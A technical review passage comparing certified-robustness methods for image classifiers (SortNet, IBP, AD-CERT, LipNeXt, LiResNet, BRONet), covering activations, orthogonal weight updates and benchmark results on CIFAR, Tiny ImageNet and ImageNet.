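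On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet leads the best ℓ∞-distance network by only 0.33 points and IBP by 5.42 points, so most of its lead over IBP comes from features it shares with ℓ∞-distance networks. In a separate experiment with identical training, Zhang and colleagues found a large gain from raising ρ above zero. The additional order statistics help, but a better training strategy can achieve much of the same gain without them.

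On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 14.0 seconds for SortNet, 18.9 for the ℓ∞-distance network and 70.4 for the best IBP method at 8/255, all on the same type of GPU. On the reduced ImageNet, an epoch took 715 seconds for the smaller SortNet, 2,192 for the larger one in the table and 16,269 for CROWN-IBP. Even the smaller SortNet's certified accuracy, 9.02 per cent, was higher than CROWN-IBP's.

### Sorting networks against bound propagation in 2026

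Bound propagation has since overtaken SortNet everywhere except on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares SortNet's 2022 figures with those of several newer methods, including its own, AD-CERT. AD-CERT trains a ReLU network on a mixture of the worst-case loss from IBP and a distillation loss, which pushes the network to make its predictions on attacked images match those of an adversarially trained teacher on clean images. After training, a verifier searches for a proof of robustness for each image, splitting hard cases into smaller ones.

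| Dataset | ε | SortNet, certified | IBP with newer settings, certified | AD-CERT, certified | AD-CERT minus SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.14 | 98.26 | 98.53 | +0.39 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.40 | 93.80 | 93.98 | +0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 56.94 | 55.99 | 65.08 | +8.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.39 | 35.28 | 35.84 | −4.55 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 18.18 | 19.82 | 28.19 | +10.01 |

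Plain IBP with newer settings beats SortNet on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, so SortNet's lead on those datasets in 2022 was partly due to weaker baselines.

At 2/255, SortNet's main problem is clean accuracy. It classifies 67.72 per cent of the images correctly, against 79.21 per cent for AD-CERT, so even if it certified every correct prediction, its certified accuracy would be less than three points above AD-CERT's.

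At 8/255, SortNet and AD-CERT have similar clean accuracy, 54.84 and 53.69 per cent, but SortNet certifies more of its correct predictions. A better verifier could raise AD-CERT's certified accuracy by less than one point, because strong attacks reduce its accuracy to 36.69 per cent. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves this benchmark out of its summary of recent gains by ReLU networks, on the grounds that Lipschitz-based methods are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

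The comparison does not isolate the effect of sorting, because the ReLU networks have seven layers with convolutions, which suit images, while SortNet is fully connected. Melis and colleagues did not retrain SortNet, and their comparison includes no newer sorting network. Zhang and colleagues had suggested a convolutional version as future work.

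## LipNeXt: the activation in billion-parameter certified networks

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, is a 1-Lipschitz image classifier with up to two billion weights. It achieves the highest deterministic certified accuracy against Euclidean perturbations in most published comparisons. Its activation is a variant of the absolute value, whereas the two strongest networks before it, LiResNet and BRONet, use MaxMin.

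### β-Abs

The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed fraction β of the channels and leaves the others alone. For d channels,

β-Abs(x)ᵢ = |xᵢ| if i ≤ βd, and xᵢ otherwise.

With the default β = 0.75, β-Abs maps the input (3, −1, 0.5, −2) to (3, 1, 0.5, −2). Its Jacobian is diagonal, with every diagonal entry 1 or −1, so β-Abs is GNP in the strict sense and therefore 1-Lipschitz. Like ReLU, it acts on each unit separately, but the theorem about constrained ReLU networks does not apply to it because the absolute value is not monotone.

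At β = 0.5, β-Abs is MaxMin up to rotations that the neighbouring orthogonal matrices can absorb. The exceptions are the final pooling and the position codes. LipNeXt adds the position codes equally to all channels, and a rotation would spread them unevenly. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two activations should be equally expressive. β-Abs also allows other amounts of nonlinearity. A layer of MaxMin folds the space d/2 times, while a layer of β-Abs with β = 0.75 folds it 3d/4 times.

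Hu and colleagues describe β-Abs as flexible and GPU-friendly, but they do not time it separately from the rest of the network. The claim is plausible, since an absolute value only clears a sign bit and needs no comparison between units. Taking an absolute value also causes no rounding error, which matters in low-precision arithmetic, but neither does MaxMin, which only moves values. The paper's sample code mistakenly takes the fraction β of the image height instead of the number of channels, which would leave a wide network almost linear for anyone who copied it. The listing is only an illustration, so the experiments may have used different code.

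### Changing only the activation

Hu and colleagues trained the same 256-million-weight network with four activations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Activation | CIFAR-10, clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4 | 72.7 | 42.6 | 56.9 | 43.5 | 21.4 |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6 | 72.9 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 43.8 | 21.7 |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
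| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 42.3 | 56.5 | 43.2 | 20.8 |

Replacing MaxMin with the default β-Abs adds 0.5 to 0.8 points. Since MaxMin and β = 0.5 are nearly equivalent, the difference of 0.2 to 0.3 points between them must come from training or chance. The table reports one figure per setting and no measure of variation, so the remaining gain from β = 0.75 is also uncertain.

Hu and colleagues explain the drop at β = 1 by noting that a layer of absolute values no longer contains the identity, because no channel passes negative numbers unchanged. The drop is small, and the absolute value is at most 0.6 points behind MaxMin here, although Chernodub and Nowicki rejected it in 2016 because they thought it converged poorly.

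### Keeping the weights orthogonal without reparameterization

BCOP, Cayley and SOC layers compute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters in every forward pass and backpropagate through that computation. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix itself and uses manifold optimization, an update rule that keeps the matrix orthogonal at every step.

Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix and G the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to X. The update has three steps:

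1. Compute XᵀG and keep only its skew-symmetric part, A = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. This removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink X.
2. Compute the matrix exponential exp(−ηA), where η is the step length. As in SOC, the result is orthogonal.
3. Multiply X by the result, which keeps X orthogonal.

For example, let X be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, G = [0 1; 0 0] and η = 0.1. An ordinary gradient step gives [1 −0.1; 0 1], whose spectral norm is 1.051. The manifold step instead rotates X by 0.05 radians. LipNeXt combines this update with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step length for each weight.

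The matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of its series are enough. LipNeXt stops at the A²/2 term when the update's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, adds one or two terms for larger updates, and computes the full exponential only when the norm is 1 or more. This takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per update.

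Stopping at A²/2 leaves the matrix not quite orthogonal, so a rotation by θ stretches vectors by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4). At the threshold this factor exceeds 1 by at most 2 parts in 10 million, which could add up to 0.02 per cent over a thousand steps. LipNeXt therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. It also averages recent updates to steady the training. Leaving out the replacement lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 by 0.9 points, and leaving out the averaging lowers it by 0.8. Going back to MaxMin lowers it by less than either.

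Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in this format on ImageNet, and BRONet needs complex numbers, for which training software has no comparably efficient format. The gain in numerical stability thus comes from the weights and the update rule, and the experiments do not link it to the activation. Brau and colleagues caution that with reduced precision, the validity of the Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout the training pipeline, not just in the final certification.

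### Shifting channels instead of convolving

Manifold optimization works for matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt avoids the problem by using no convolutions in its blocks. It exchanges information between positions by shifting some channels by one position. By default, one sixteenth of the channels moves in each of the four directions and three quarters stay in place. Values that leave the image on one side re-enter on the other, so the shift is a permutation and preserves length.

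Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around the image. Such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. A short argument proves this for one-dimensional signals at least twice as long as the kernel. The columns of the convolution's matrix are shifted copies of the kernel, and they must be perpendicular for the convolution to preserve length. If the kernel had two or more non-zero weights, we could shift one copy until its first non-zero weight overlapped only the last non-zero weight of another. The inner product of the two columns would then be the product of these weights, which is not zero.

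The theorem needs an image larger than the kernel, a condition missing from the published statement. On a signal of three positions, the kernel (2, 2, −1)/3 also preserves length, although it is not a shift. This exception does not affect LipNeXt, which uses shifts.

A complete block computes

β-Abs( M Rᵀ S( R(x + p) ) + b ),

where S is the shift, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position, p is a learned code for the position and b is a bias. Without R, the shift would always move the same channels. Every operation in the block preserves the gradient norm, so the gradient passes through all 32 blocks at full length.

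The pooling layer after the blocks replaces each channel with its Euclidean norm over all positions. Its gradient for each channel is a vector of length 1, so this layer is also GNP.

Removing the shift lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2 to 53.6 per cent. Shifting every channel lowers it to 67.4 per cent, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were. Removing the position codes lowers it to 72.1 per cent.

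Shifts also replace transformers' attention layers, which are not Lipschitz. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) tried Lipschitz versions of attention in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, but none came close to the certified accuracy of their convolutional network.

### LiResNet and BRONet

That convolutional network was LiResNet, which Hu and colleagues describe as the first to bring fast deterministic certificates to ImageNet. For an ordinary residual block x + g(x), adding the Lipschitz constants of the two terms gives a loose bound, as it does for a CPL. In LiResNet, g is a single convolution without an activation, so the whole block is linear and the power method can estimate its spectral norm directly. MaxMin activations between the blocks supply the nonlinearity.

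LiResNet's loss, EMMA, penalizes large Lipschitz constants, so the network does not force its convolutions to be orthogonal. EMMA extends GloRo, which accounts only for the closest competing class. With many classes, that class changes often. Early in training, it differed from one epoch to the next for over 30 per cent of Tiny ImageNet images, compared with about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. EMMA raises the score of every wrong class by the most it could gain on the correct class within the target radius, but never above the correct score. Every class that could match the correct class's score within the radius is therefore treated as tied with it. LipNeXt uses the same loss.

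*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) builds on LiResNet by adding eight dense layers, making them orthogonal and improving the use of generated training images. Dense layers add millions of weights for little computation, and they cause little overfitting in Lipschitz networks.

BRONet keeps the general design of LiResNet, including MaxMin, but makes most of its convolutions orthogonal with the formula

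W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. If V has one column, W is the Householder reflection that Singla and colleagues use in their activation. With n columns, W reverses n directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula needs no iteration, unlike BCOP and SOC, and BRONet applies it separately to each frequency of the image.

BRONet also has a new loss, logit annealing, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the correct class. The factor is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so images with a large margin contribute very little to the loss.

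### Results on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet

The table compares the networks when trained without generated images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255 and 108/255, in per cent. The parameter counts are for the CIFAR networks.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 / 69.8 / 42.9 | 53.0 / 40.2 / 19.2 | 40.9 / 26.2 / 8.9 |
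| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 / 70.6 / 42.5 | 54.3 / 40.2 / 20.3 | 41.2 / 29.0 / 12.1 |
| LipNeXt, width 1,024 | 64M | 81.5 / 71.2 / 45.9 | 53.3 / 41.3 / 21.8 | 42.5 / 32.0 / 15.2 |
| LipNeXt, width 2,048 | 256M | 85.0 / 73.2 / 43.3 | 57.4 / 44.1 / 22.2 | 45.5 / 35.0 / 18.0 |

At a similar size, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100 at the smaller radius, and by 3.4 and 1.5 points at the larger one. Older networks trained for large margins are still competitive at 108/255. On CIFAR-10, AOL's 49.0 per cent is higher than either LipNeXt model's result, though its clean accuracy is much lower. On CIFAR-100, SLL matches the larger LipNeXt's 22.2 per cent.

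The Tiny ImageNet comparison may overstate LipNeXt's lead over LiResNet. The figure of 26.2 per cent for LiResNet comes from a rerun by the BRONet team, whereas the 2023 LiResNet paper reports 33.6 per cent. Different training data might explain the gap. The larger LipNeXt beats the 2023 figure by 1.4 points.

These certificates are still conservative, even though the networks preserve most of the gradient norm. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, a smaller BRONet correctly classified 62.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under a strong attack of size 108/255, but only 40.4 per cent had a certificate. Some of the difference may be images that the network would misclassify under a stronger attack.

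### ImageNet and the gain of eight points

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, 36/255 model | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 model | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

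Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii, because radius 1 is about seven times 36/255. The claimed gain of up to 8 points in certified accuracy is at radius 1, where LipNeXt reaches 22.4 per cent and the 2023 LiResNet, which is about 40 times smaller, reaches 14.2 per cent. The paper gives no result for BRONet at this radius. Most of the gain seems to come from classifying more images correctly, since clean accuracy more than doubled while the share of correct predictions with a certificate fell from 76 to 55 per cent.

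At 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images. With two million generated images, BRONet is 0.5 points behind the two-billion-weight LipNeXt and slightly ahead of the smaller LipNeXt. LipNeXt's ImageNet results do not use generated images, which might improve them too.

LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. On eight H100 GPUs, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with one billion weights and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

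To measure the effect of size alone, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes and certified it at radius 1. At a depth of 32 blocks, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplies the weights by 16, raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised it from 22.4 to 26.2 per cent, but 128 blocks reached only 26.8. The smallest network in the width comparison has 64 million weights, about the size of LiResNet. The largest scored 7.1 points higher, which suggests that size could explain most of the 8-point gain on the full dataset.

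### What raised certified accuracy after 2019

The activation has barely changed since the BCOP network of 2019, which already used MaxMin. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, from that network to the best LipNeXt.

| Network | Certified accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| BCOP, 2019 | 58.3 | – |
| LipNeXt, 64M weights | 71.2 | +12.9 |
| Widened to 256M weights | 73.2 | +2.0 |
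| Trained with generated images as well | 79.2 | +6.0 |
| Widened to 512M weights | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Replacing MaxMin with β-Abs accounts for about 0.5 points of the total 23.4-point gain, if the single-run ablation is reliable. The first step, worth 12.9 points, combines changes in loss, architecture, size and training that no experiment separates. The order of the steps also matters, because widening LipNeXt without generated images lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With generated images, the 512-million-weight network reaches 55.8 per cent at that radius.

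The BRONet experiments measure some of these effects separately on ImageNet. The baseline LiResNet has 35.3 per cent certified accuracy at 36/255. The new loss adds 1.3 points, then a norm-preserving pooling layer adds 0.5, orthogonal convolutions add 0.5 and generated images add 3.1.

The choice of convolution made a modest difference on CIFAR-10 when the BRONet paper compared seven kinds of layer in the same architecture, with the same loss and four million generated images. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 ranged from 76.4 per cent for LOT to 78.3 per cent for BRO, although networks with some types, including LOT, had fewer layers because of memory limits. LiResNet's regularized convolutions, which need not be orthogonal, reached 78.1 per cent.

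All of these networks use MaxMin or β-Abs between their layers, and neither the LipNeXt nor the BRONet experiments test ReLU in that position. The experiments therefore show that switching between GNP activations matters little, but they don't show how much accuracy a network of this size would lose without one. No one appears to have published higher deterministic ℓ2 certified accuracies on ImageNet since LipNeXt.
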